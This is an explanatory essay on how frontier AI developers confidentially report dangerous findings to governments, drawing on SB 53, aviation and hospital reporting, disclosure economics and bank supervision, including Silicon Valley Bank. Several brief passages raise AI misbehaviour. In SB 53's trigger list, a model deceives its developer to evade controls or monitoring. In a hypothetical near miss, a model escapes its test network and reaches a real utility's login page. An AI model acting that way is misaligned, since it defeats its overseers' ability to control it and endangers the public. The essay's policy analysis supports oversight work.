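# Confidential reporting from AI developers to governments, and what is withheld

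## What is a confidential disclosure channel?

A confidential disclosure channel is a way for a company to give a government information that the public cannot see, under rules on who may read it and how they may use it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before release and learn things that nobody else knows, for example that a model can help with a cyberattack or that a safeguard does not work. Governments want this information because they are responsible for public safety and often cannot run the tests themselves, but some of it is too dangerous to publish. Banks, pilots and drug makers have used confidential channels for decades. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the channels are new and some are still informal.

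### One finding and its readers

Suppose a frontier developer's security team gives an unreleased model a copy of the control software that several hundred water utilities run. In an afternoon, the model finds a previously unknown flaw and writes a working attack. The test harms nobody, but a dozen of the developer's employees now know about a flaw that the utilities are unaware of.

The company's board has to decide whether to release the model, delay it or pay for better safeguards. It needs to know how bad the finding is and how sure the team is, but it doesn't need the attack code.

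A regulator asks about a company's conduct, such as whether it followed the law and its own safety policy, when it ran a particular test, and who had access to the model that week.

A security agency needs full details of the flaw quickly because it can get the software repaired. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system inside the US government, describes a similar scenario. The developer's finding reaches the National Security Council, and federal agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find and patch flaws across critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model, but its attacks achieve very little. The scenario was written to support the proposal, so its good outcome is to be expected, but it shows that early private notice is meant to give time for repairs before the capability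 spreads.

Other developers would also want to know, since their next models can probably do the same. They need the test and the safeguards that worked, but the company will not want to share its training methods. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed separating the two kinds of information. Details of training runs would go only to government. Risks, incidents and countermeasures would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that contribute reports of their own.

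The public, which includes everyone who drinks the water, has a fair claim to know that companies are building systems like this. But the attack code has to stay secret, because publishing it would give it to anyone who wanted to use it. Specialists call such a finding an information hazard, meaning true information that would help someone do harm if it were published.

### The five features of a channel

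Five features describe any confidential disclosure channel: what triggers a report, what the report must contain, who may read it, what the reader may do with it, and what happens if a developer doesn't report. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, is a convenient example.

The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which a frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

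- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
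- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The water-utility finding is none of these. It might still reach the state, because large frontier developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue) must regularly send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. But a finding about what outsiders could do with the model after release does not obviously belong in those summaries. So the company could know about the flaw, keep quiet for months and plausibly break no reporting rule. Reporting triggers are hard to define well. *Coordinated Disclosure* warns that vague definitions produce too many reports from companies afraid of liability for silence, and too few from companies afraid that a report will fall outside the legal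 protections.

California asks that a report give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. This is enough to alert an official but not to work out the cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting frameworks and finds that they differ a good deal in how much technical detail they request. It attributes this to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. A form that supports causal analysis has to be longer than one that only flags events for investigation.

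California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. That office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The reports are therefore closed to the public but can be shared fairly widely within government. Only staff with a specific need to know may see summaries about internal use. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients who can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity findings might therefore go to different agencies.

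SB 53 has very few rules on what readers may do with a report. A use restriction lets the receiving body use a report for some purposes, such as warning others, but not for purposes such as imposing penalties. California has no use restriction for incident reports. The Attorney General may forward the reports, and so presumably sees them, and is the only official who can sue a developer for penalties under the act.

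Every frontier developer has a duty to report, but the penalty clause names only large ones, which face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. In a purely voluntary channel, there is no legal penalty for failing to report.

### Confidentiality, privilege, anonymity and immunity

The word "confidential" is often used for four separate protections. Confidentiality in the strict sense means the public cannot read the report. Legal privilege means courts cannot demand it. Anonymity means the reader does not know who sent it. Immunity means nobody can use the report against the reporter. A company may have any one of these without the others, and a promise of "confidential treatment" usually covers only the first.

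Hospitals in the United States get two of the four protections by statute. When a hospital analyses a medical error and reports the analysis to a patient safety organisation, the U.S. Code makes that analysis privileged, so it cannot be subpoenaed or admitted as evidence in a civil court. A separate clause makes it confidential, with a fine of up to $10,000 for anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material. The exceptions also differ. A hospital may show the analysis to its accrediting body without breaching confidentiality, and the analysis remains privileged. Neither protection covers the patient's medical record, so an injured patient's lawyer can get the record but not the hospital's analysis.

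Aviation illustrates the other two. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a scheme in which pilots, mechanics and controllers report safety problems to the space agency NASA instead of to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, keeps no copy, and deletes identifying details from the rest. The reporter is therefore anonymous to the FAA, though NASA briefly knows who they are.

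Immunity comes in two parts. The FAA promises not to use the reports in enforcement, which is a use restriction. It also offers a safe harbour, a rule that shields someone from a stated legal consequence if they report in the required way. Even if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
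- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign of incompetence;
- the FAA has found no violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person filed a report within ten days.

The FAA may still record a finding of violation. The arrangement also encourages pilots to report without requiring them to, since a pilot who files nothing has no safe harbour if the FAA finds out about the violation anyway.

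*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which lawmakers cited in the text of SB 53, noted that some reporting systems encourage reports by allowing them to be anonymous or confidential, and that aviation also offers limited immunity. The legislature made companies' incident reports confidential by exempting them from the state's public records law, but did not include privilege or immunity. Anonymity would be hard to provide because there are few frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues point out that readers might recognise a company from the evaluations it runs. They would withhold companies' names from competitors and outside experts but let a trustworthy government reader see them.

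Suppose now that the invented developer's lawyer writes a memo on the water-utility finding, covering what the company must do and what it might be liable for. The company volunteers the memo to a federal agency, which promises to keep it from the public and does. The company has confidentiality. It has no anonymity, since its name is at the top of the page, and no immunity, since the agency promised secrecy and nothing else. It has also lost the privilege it started with. In a 2012 case that grew out of the long fight between DC Comics and the heirs of Superman's creators, a federal appeals court held that voluntarily giving privileged papers to the government waives the privilege towards everybody, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) recounts. A confidentiality agreement made afterwards does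 not repair the damage, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Selective Waiver” of Attorney-Client Privilege*. If someone later attacks a utility through that flaw, the utility can sue the developer and demand the memo. (An engineer's ordinary test log would normally have had no privilege to lose.)

### Information sharing, incident reporting and the near miss

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share safety information with one another. Information sharing, as the paper describes it, is continuous and usually voluntary, goes in several directions, and concerns risks that have not yet caused problems. For example,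 a developer shares information when it briefs an agency on a new capability. Incident reporting starts with a specific event that meets set criteria. The information goes only from the company to the authority, usually because a law requires it.

The invented finding belongs on the sharing side because nothing has happened yet. If the model instead got out of its test network and reached the login page of a real utility before an engineer cut the connection, that would be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would meet California's definition only if the model deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred and leaves out near misses. So the event would be too harmless for the formal channel, and it is also the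 sort of event a company would rather not volunteer through an informal one.

The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad mandatory triggers produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are hard to notice, and that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can create a legal duty to report. Both points are reasonable, but they come from the companies that would have to do the reporting, and voluntary sharing lets each company decide which of its near misses to disclose. Other researchers, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, although this would mean more work for everyone who writes or reads the reports. AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, though such systems are standard in older high-risk industries.

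The aviation scheme suggests there are options between compulsion and goodwill, since it is a permanent, formal channel that compels nobody to report. It routinely takes reports of near collisions. It does not protect reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with names attached. California's incident channel is nearly the reverse, because apart from the deception clause, it applies only after someone has been harmed.

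### Two kinds of withholding

An AI developer can withhold a finding from the government, or it can report the finding to the government and both can withhold it from the public. A confidential disclosure channel that solves the first problem can easily create the second.

SB 53 allows some information to be kept from the government and some from the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks may take that information to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the act protects them from retaliation. The incident reports that companies do file may never become public. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised,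 aggregated yearly summary of them, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A case of joint withholding became public in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public learned that the weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat, and that a newer family of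 encryption standards does not share them, but the companies are not publishing their methods.

There is a good argument for withholding the methods. They are clearly an information hazard, and the people who most need to act, those who run systems on the older cryptography, can start replacing it without knowing how the attack works. But withholding them also leaves the public unable to check on either the government or the companies. The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the two when a company reports a new weakness. They also cannot see whether the companies handed over everything they had. The statement describes the reporting as prompt, but the companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long they took to tell the government.

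## When does it pay a company to report bad news?

An AI developer decides in private whether to tell a government about a finding. Economists have studied choices like this since the early 1980s, mostly in the case of sellers deciding what to tell buyers. They found early on that, under some conditions, companies reveal even bad news when no law requires it. AI developers meet few of those conditions, but the reasons the result fails for them help explain what a confidential channel could change.

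### Why silence can look like the worst case

Suppose an agency grades models from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), and all five grades are equally common. The agency makes developers spend $10 million on safeguards per grade point. Each developer knows its model's grade from testing and can prove it. It may withhold the grade but cannot lie about it.

If every developer kept quiet, the agency would assume the average, grade 3, and each would pay $30 million. A developer with a grade 1 or 2 model does better by showing its results. Only developers with grade 3, 4 and 5 models then stay silent, and their average is 4, so the developer with the grade 3 model would now rather show its results and pay $30 million than keep quiet and pay $40 million. That raises the average among the silent to 4.5, so the developer with the grade 4 model shows its results too. Only the developer with the grade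 5 model is still silent, and the agency can infer its grade.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples inside could truthfully have written "at least three" on it. The argument works even for a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a "persuasion game", whose players might be a salesman and a customer, or a regulated firm and its regulator.

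Both proofs make strong assumptions about what the buyer knows and can check. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check the label for free. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is much harder than verifying a test result. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium of that version (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the seller reports only the most favourable facts. A developer behaving this way, with forty test results and an official who has time to read five, would send the five most reassuring.

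### What stops the unravelling

One obstacle is the cost of disclosure, which Robert Verrecchia added to the model as a fixed amount in 1983, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The cost might be the expense of verifying the information or the harm done when competitors read it. Suppose disclosing test results costs a developer $8 million. Developers with grades 1, 2 and 3 still disclose. But the grade 4 developer would pay $48 million in total if it disclosed and $45 million if it stayed silent alongside grade 5, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops there.

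Another obstacle is that outsiders may not know whether the company has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not reduce the firm's future earnings. One reason is that outsiders cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

This doubt changes the example considerably. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Their models average grade 3. The other 50 have results, ten at each grade. If the developers with grades 4 and 5 keep quiet, the silent group has 70 members, 50 with an average grade of 3 and 20 with an average of 4.5. The agency cannot tell them apart, so it assumes a grade of about 3.4 and charges each of them $34 million. Silence saves each grade 5 developer $16 million and each grade 4 developer $6 million. Grade 3 developers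 still disclose, since they then pay only $30 million. The developers that never tested each pay $4 million more than they would if the agency knew they had no results.

Developers hide less when the agency has less doubt about whether they have tested. If only ten of the 100 had not tested, the agency would charge a silent developer about $43 million, and developers at grade 4 would come forward, but those at grade 5 would still hide. Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed this kind of partial disclosure in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, and Smith's version of the proof shows that some withholding continues as long as any doubt remains. This is a problem for a safety agency because the withheld news is always the worst.

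### The cost of reporting and the cost of exposure

Whether it pays a developer to report a finding it could hide depends partly on how likely the finding is to come out anyway. Suppose reporting costs the company R, and hiding the finding costs it F if the finding comes out, which happens with probability q. Reporting pays when R is less than q times F. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) uses essentially this rule for lawbreakers who can confess.

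For an AI developer, R might include a delayed release, an investigation, lawsuits that quote the report, and the risk that a rival hears of it. The finding could come out through an employee, an outside tester or an accident. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars.

| Situation | R | q | F | q × F | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | Silence |
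| Legal protection for reports | 15 | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | Reporting |
| Exposure more likely | 40 | 0.25 | 200 | 50 | Reporting |
| Exposure more costly | 40 | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | Reporting |

Protection is therefore one of several ways to get a company to make the same report. Whistleblower rules and inspections raise q, and larger penalties raise F. Whether real protections lower R by anything like this much is an empirical question.

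F can be small. California's penalty for failing to report an incident is at most $1 million per violation, and as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes, the state's law creates no new liability for harms that AI causes. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, a single $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, which is less than almost any real R. The rest of F has to come from older liability law, or from customers and investors who lose trust in the company.

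Raising q or F can also reduce disclosure. In Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, a seller caught hiding an unfavourable estimate pays damages to the buyer. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset that comes with no information, which makes silence more profitable. A fine that goes to the state doesn't have this effect.

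When an inspector looks for problems and finds none, the public trusts the product more, so a company that has successfully hidden a problem gains more from hiding it. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) calls this drawback of inspections the confidence effect. Because of it, a regulator in some markets that inspects more often would also need a larger fine to keep companies as honest as before.

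### Whether to look

Before a company decides whether to report a test result, it decides whether to run the test at all, and if it doesn't, it has no result to report.

This example uses the starting figures from the table and assumes that one model in five has a dangerous flaw. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $3 million. A clean result is worth $5 million, because customers pay more for a model that has passed. A hidden flaw costs the developer $20 million on average (q times F), whether or not the developer knows about it, so a developer that never tests expects to lose a fifth of that, or $4 million.

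If the developer may keep bad results to itself, the test costs $3 million and brings in an average of $4 million from clean results. The expected loss from a hidden flaw stays at $4 million. Overall, the developer expects to lose $3 million with the test, compared with $4 million without it, so it tests.

If a law now requires developers to report every flaw they find, and the developer obeys it, the developer has a one-in-five chance of paying the full R of $40 million, an expected cost of $8 million. Testing now has an expected loss of $7 million, while not testing still has an expected loss of $4 million, so the developer stops testing. The agency then receives neither reports of flaws nor clean results.

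| Rule | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 4 | 3 | Tests and hides any flaw |
| Duty to report findings | 4 | 7 | Does not test |
| Duty to report, and a penalty of 5 for not testing | 9 | 7 | Tests and reports |
| Duty to report, with protection that cuts R to 15 | 4 | 2 | Tests and reports |

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, makes the general version of this argument. If firms' knowledge is held fixed, a duty to disclose is better for customers. But firms learn more when they are free to keep quiet about bad results, and they publish some of what they learn because it is good news. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better overall. Dahm and colleagues, who have drug trials in mind, find that stricter enforcement reduces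 both selective reporting and testing. In one of their examples, the best policy leaves some information hidden.

Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should simply require them to disclose the results. Real testing duties are narrower than that. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A minimum testing duty corrects the incentive only for the tests the regulator thought to name. An AI regulator would have to name them before knowing what the next model can do.

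The example leaves out an important reason to test, which is that a developer can fix what it finds. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this point about worrying uses of models inside the company, which a developer can deal with before they lead to incidents or enforcement if it finds them early. This incentive is probably strongest for flaws that would hurt the developer's own customers or staff. It is weaker when the harm would fall on strangers, such as the customers of a water utility.

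Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so information about the risk doesn't affect what they buy. This result is hard to apply to a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

### Lower penalties for those who come forward

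Some findings reveal that the company broke a rule. Protecting the company from the penalty in these cases requires more care, because that penalty may be why other companies follow the rule.

Suppose a developer can save $18 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires. The regulator catches one offender in ten and fines it $200 million. Skipping the safeguard therefore costs $20 million on average, so the developer complies. Kaplow and Shavell propose letting anyone who confesses pay a guaranteed fine of $20 million, or slightly less. Skipping costs about as much as before, so hardly any more companies break the rule. But those that do break it now confess, which saves the regulator the cost of investigating them. Confessors that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a $200 million fine.

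With full immunity, the developer could skip the safeguard, confess, and keep the $18 million. Even cutting R to 15, which was low enough to encourage reporting, would be too generous, because 15 is less than the 18 saved by skipping the safeguard. A protected channel for misconduct has to leave reporting only slightly cheaper than silence. It can safely remove costs unrelated to the offence, such as leaks to competitors, as long as the penalty for the underlying harm remains. When a properly run test reveals a dangerous capability, nobody has done anything wrong, so there is no conduct to deter and R can be as low as the government likes. The aviation scheme makes a similar distinction by refusing protection for crimes and accidents.

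The right discount also depends on when the company confesses. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its fine should be $180 million below the full one. If a journalist has already started asking questions and the chance is one in two, the discount should fall to $100 million. Kaplow and Shavell make the same point about suspects who confess before the police have much evidence. An early report is also more useful, because prompt word of a toxic spill, for example, helps people contain it.

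In practice, many offenders stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest this is because discounts are often too small, some people underestimate the penalty or don't realise they have done anything reportable, and others know their chance of detection is unusually low. The last reason fits AI developers fairly well. If a handful of employees tested an unreleased model on the company's own computers, the company might put its chance of detection, q, at 0.05. Silence would then cost it $10 million on average, less than the $15 million cost of even a protected report.

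### Reports that nobody can check

When the agency can't verify what a developer tells it, a false report is as easy to write as a true one, and the developer's interests limit what it can credibly say. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the informed party, here the developer, then reports only the range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The agency wants its response to match the severity, and the developer always wants a response 10 points weaker. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the response it gets and the one it wants. If the agency believed exact numbers, a developer with a severity of 60 would report 50. The agency would learn to add 10 to every report, developers would lower their numbers further, and the numbers would soon be useless.

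Two vague messages can still be credible, "below 70" and "above 70". The agency responds at the midpoint of the reported range, 35 or 85. At a severity of exactly 70, the developer would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers the weaker response when severity is below 70 and the stronger one when severity is above 70, so it reports the correct range.

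The number of usable ranges depends on how far apart the two sides' preferred responses are. A developer that wanted a response only 2 points weaker could credibly use up to five ranges, while one that wanted a response 25 points weaker could convey nothing. So a company that reports "elevated risk" to an official is not necessarily being evasive, since a more precise statement might not be believable. Protection could also help, because a developer that fears the agency's response less has less reason to slant its report.

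### How AI developers fit the theory

There are only a few frontier developers, but Grossman's monopoly result implies that this alone would not prevent unravelling. The difficulty is that agencies can't tell what each company has found. They know that these companies test their models heavily, but not whether anybody at a particular company gave a model the control software for water utilities and asked it to look for flaws. In the example with 100 developers, the agency knew how many had run the test, so it could draw sensible conclusions from a developer's silence. Real agencies have no such statistics, because there are only a few companies and a new kind of model appears every few months.

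Verification is a more serious problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists advantages that a developer's researchers may have over anyone trying to repeat their work: privileged access to the model, the company's computing power, and unpublished test software. An official can run a piece of attack code to see whether it works, but it is hard for outsiders to check a company's claim that its safeguards held up under weeks of attempts to break them, or that it found nothing else. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose*, developers are likely to be reluctant to share the results of such stress tests when they suggest that safeguards are weak.

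One remedy is to put independent evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much of what they find should become public. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to let evaluators in, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the review, and the company faces no public pressure to act on it. This is an awkward trade in the R, q and F model because secrecy lowers both R and q.

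Reporting bad news can also hurt a company by helping its rivals, a harm that the older models mostly treated as fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders to the need for repairs, but it also showed competitors that a model with this ability had been built. Ding (2026) starts from this case in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, but concedes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that developers respond to news of each other's progress in general. OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

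In Ding's model, a laboratory finds a danger that it can prove and decides whether to warn the public. A rival sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Laboratories with an advanced project lose most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In the worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A large enough reward for public warnings nearly doubles their number, but the rival then speeds up after every one, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could warn the public.

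A confidential channel works much better. Ding adds one that the rival cannot see. Because it reaches fewer defenders, an advanced laboratory gets 0.25 units less benefit from using it than from warning publicly, but a public warning that leads the rival to pursue would lose the laboratory 3 units. The two channels are therefore equally attractive when one public warning in twelve leads to pursuit. The model settles at that rate, about 8%, compared with 61% without the confidential channel. The share of advanced laboratories that report through either channel rises from 18% to 31%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

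Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't predict what a real channel would achieve. They do show that immunity and secrecy protect against different things. A promise not to prosecute doesn't protect a developer from competitors, so one that is mainly worried about losing its lead needs secrecy more than immunity. Secrecy protects the developer only if its reports don't leak. Ding assumes that the rival learns nothing from the confidential channel, but California can share its incident reports widely within government, and any recipient could leak them.

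## What does banking supervision show about secret reporting?

A confidential channel is useful only if the reports stay secret and somebody acts on them. US bank supervision has been a test of both since the 1860s, when federal examiners began collecting bad news from banks in private. Three federal agencies do most of this work: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits.

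### How an examination works

Bank examiners start with the bank's records. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Each large bank has a dedicated team of examiners who meet its managers regularly and read its internal risk reports between formal examinations. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank regulators can also interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, whereas legal privilege typically limits such interviews in securities and criminal investigations.

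The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. The examiners also give the bank an overall grade, which is a judgement rather than an average of the six.

If a bank needs to fix something, the examiners send it a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention." A bank with worse problems may have to sign a confidential memorandum of understanding that commits it to fixing them. The next step up is a formal order, which is generally public.

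Everything before that step is confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's version of the rules is Part 261 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*. Under these rules, the term covers whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising a bank, plus anything derived from it. All of this information is the Federal Reserve's property, even when the bank holds the documents. A bank may show it to its directors, staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who sign an agreement. The bank needs permission to share it with almost anyone else.

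A bank's own business records are not confidential supervisory information, although the copies in the Federal Reserve's files are. For example, a bank can publish a spreadsheet of bond losses that it made for itself, but not the examiners' opinion of it.

The ban covers good ratings too. Moore & Van Allen's *Navigating the Complexities of CSI* quotes a 2005 advisory in which the agencies reminded banks that they may not reveal their CAMELS ratings to outsiders without permission. Insurers had been asking for the ratings before they would cover banks' directors. If strong banks could disclose their ratings, insurers would infer that the banks that stayed silent were weak, so protecting weak banks' secrecy depends on stopping strong banks from disclosing.

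### Keeping the file out of court

Two legal protections help keep supervisory records out of lawsuits. The bank examination privilege protects the agency's opinions and recommendations from people suing the bank, but does not generally cover purely factual material. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank can't waive it. It is also qualified, meaning that a court can override it for a good enough reason. Under Part 261, a banker who receives a subpoena for supervisory information must tell the Federal Reserve, appear at the appointed time and "respectfully decline" to answer. The banker must usually keep declining even if the court orders an answer, unless it is a federal court that has given the Federal Reserve a chance to object.

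The other protection concerns the bank's own secrets. The invented AI developer lost the privilege in its lawyer's memo by volunteering the memo to an agency. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which JD Supra quotes, a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisor in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. The supervisor can read a bank's memo and act on it, but a customer suing the bank still can't get it.

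Whether a supervisor can demand such a memo is disputed. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that it can't, partly because clients tell their lawyers less if someone else may read the advice. A rule requiring banks to disclose more could therefore lead their lawyers to write less down.

Confidentiality and privilege do not give the bank immunity. If a banker admits to an examiner that the bank's controls are poor, the examiner can still lower the bank's rating, order the bank to fix them or recommend a penalty.

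### The case for secrecy

Defenders of this secrecy usually make two arguments, one about candour and one about bank runs. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin to bank executives, gives the official version of the candour argument, which is that supervision depends on candid exchange, and this requires keeping information from the public.

The argument for keeping bank supervision secret has three premises: examiners need information from bankers that they can't obtain by compulsion, bankers would withhold it if the public could read it, and the benefit to supervision outweighs what depositors and investors lose by not knowing. The first is only partly true, because examiners can compel bankers to hand over some of what they need. An examiner can demand a loan file, but it is much harder to demand a manager's private doubts about the bank's strategy, because the examiner doesn't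 know to ask about them. The second is plausible but hard to test, because supervision has been secret for so long that there is little to compare it with.

In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) studied a related question, whether tough supervisors lead banks to hide bad news. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks in the US, and Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi had earlier found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap varies by state, so Costello and colleagues used it to measure how lenient each state's regulator is. They found that stricter regulators were more likely to make banks adopt accounting choices that lowered their reported income, including corrections to accounts already filed.

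Stricter supervision therefore seems to have led banks to report more bad news. But examiners could check these figures against the bank's books. The study also compared stricter and more lenient supervisors, rather than confidential and public reports, so it provides little evidence on whether confidentiality makes people more candid about doubts they haven't recorded.

The argument about runs goes as follows:

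1. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, and those who leave first get paid in full.
2. News of a poor rating would make many of them leave at once.
3. A run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.
4. Secrecy gives supervisors time to make the bank repair itself, and they use that time.

The first premise is strongest for deposits above the insurance limit of $250,000, because insurance covers smaller deposits in full. The second and third are reasonable for a bank that is weak but solvent. These two justify delay more than permanent secrecy, because a bank that has closed can't suffer a run. The fourth is about the supervisors, and the public can normally check it only after a bank has failed.

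### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and the bank had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It failed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of SVB, along with more than two dozen confidential documents from the bank's file.

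The supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's review lists the 31 safety and soundness findings that were open when SVB failed, three times the average for similar banks. Fifteen concerned information technology, data or outside vendors, and six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and examiners had opened it less than four months before the bank failed.

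| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue the six liquidity findings. They consider rating governance "deficient" but put the decision off |
| May 2022 | Three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | The governance downgrade arrives. Staff plan a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling |
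| 1 December 2022 | Staff warn senior officials that liquidity is the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | Regulators close the bank. The memorandum is still a draft |

The December memo came close to predicting the failure. Clients had already withdrawn $49 billion that year, an eighth of their total balances, and the memo warned that selling bonds to cover further withdrawals could mean large losses. It reached senior supervisors in San Francisco and Washington fourteen weeks before the run.

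Staff had put off SVB's downgrade in 2021 because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and they thought they lacked the evidence to reverse that rating. That year they also told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped it because they believed policymakers would not pursue it. Circulating drafts among several offices delayed the later memorandum, and staff held it up further while they considered whether to wait for upcoming examinations.

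The fourth premise did not hold in this case. Secrecy gave the supervisors sixteen months after the liquidity findings to get the bank's problems fixed, and they did not succeed.

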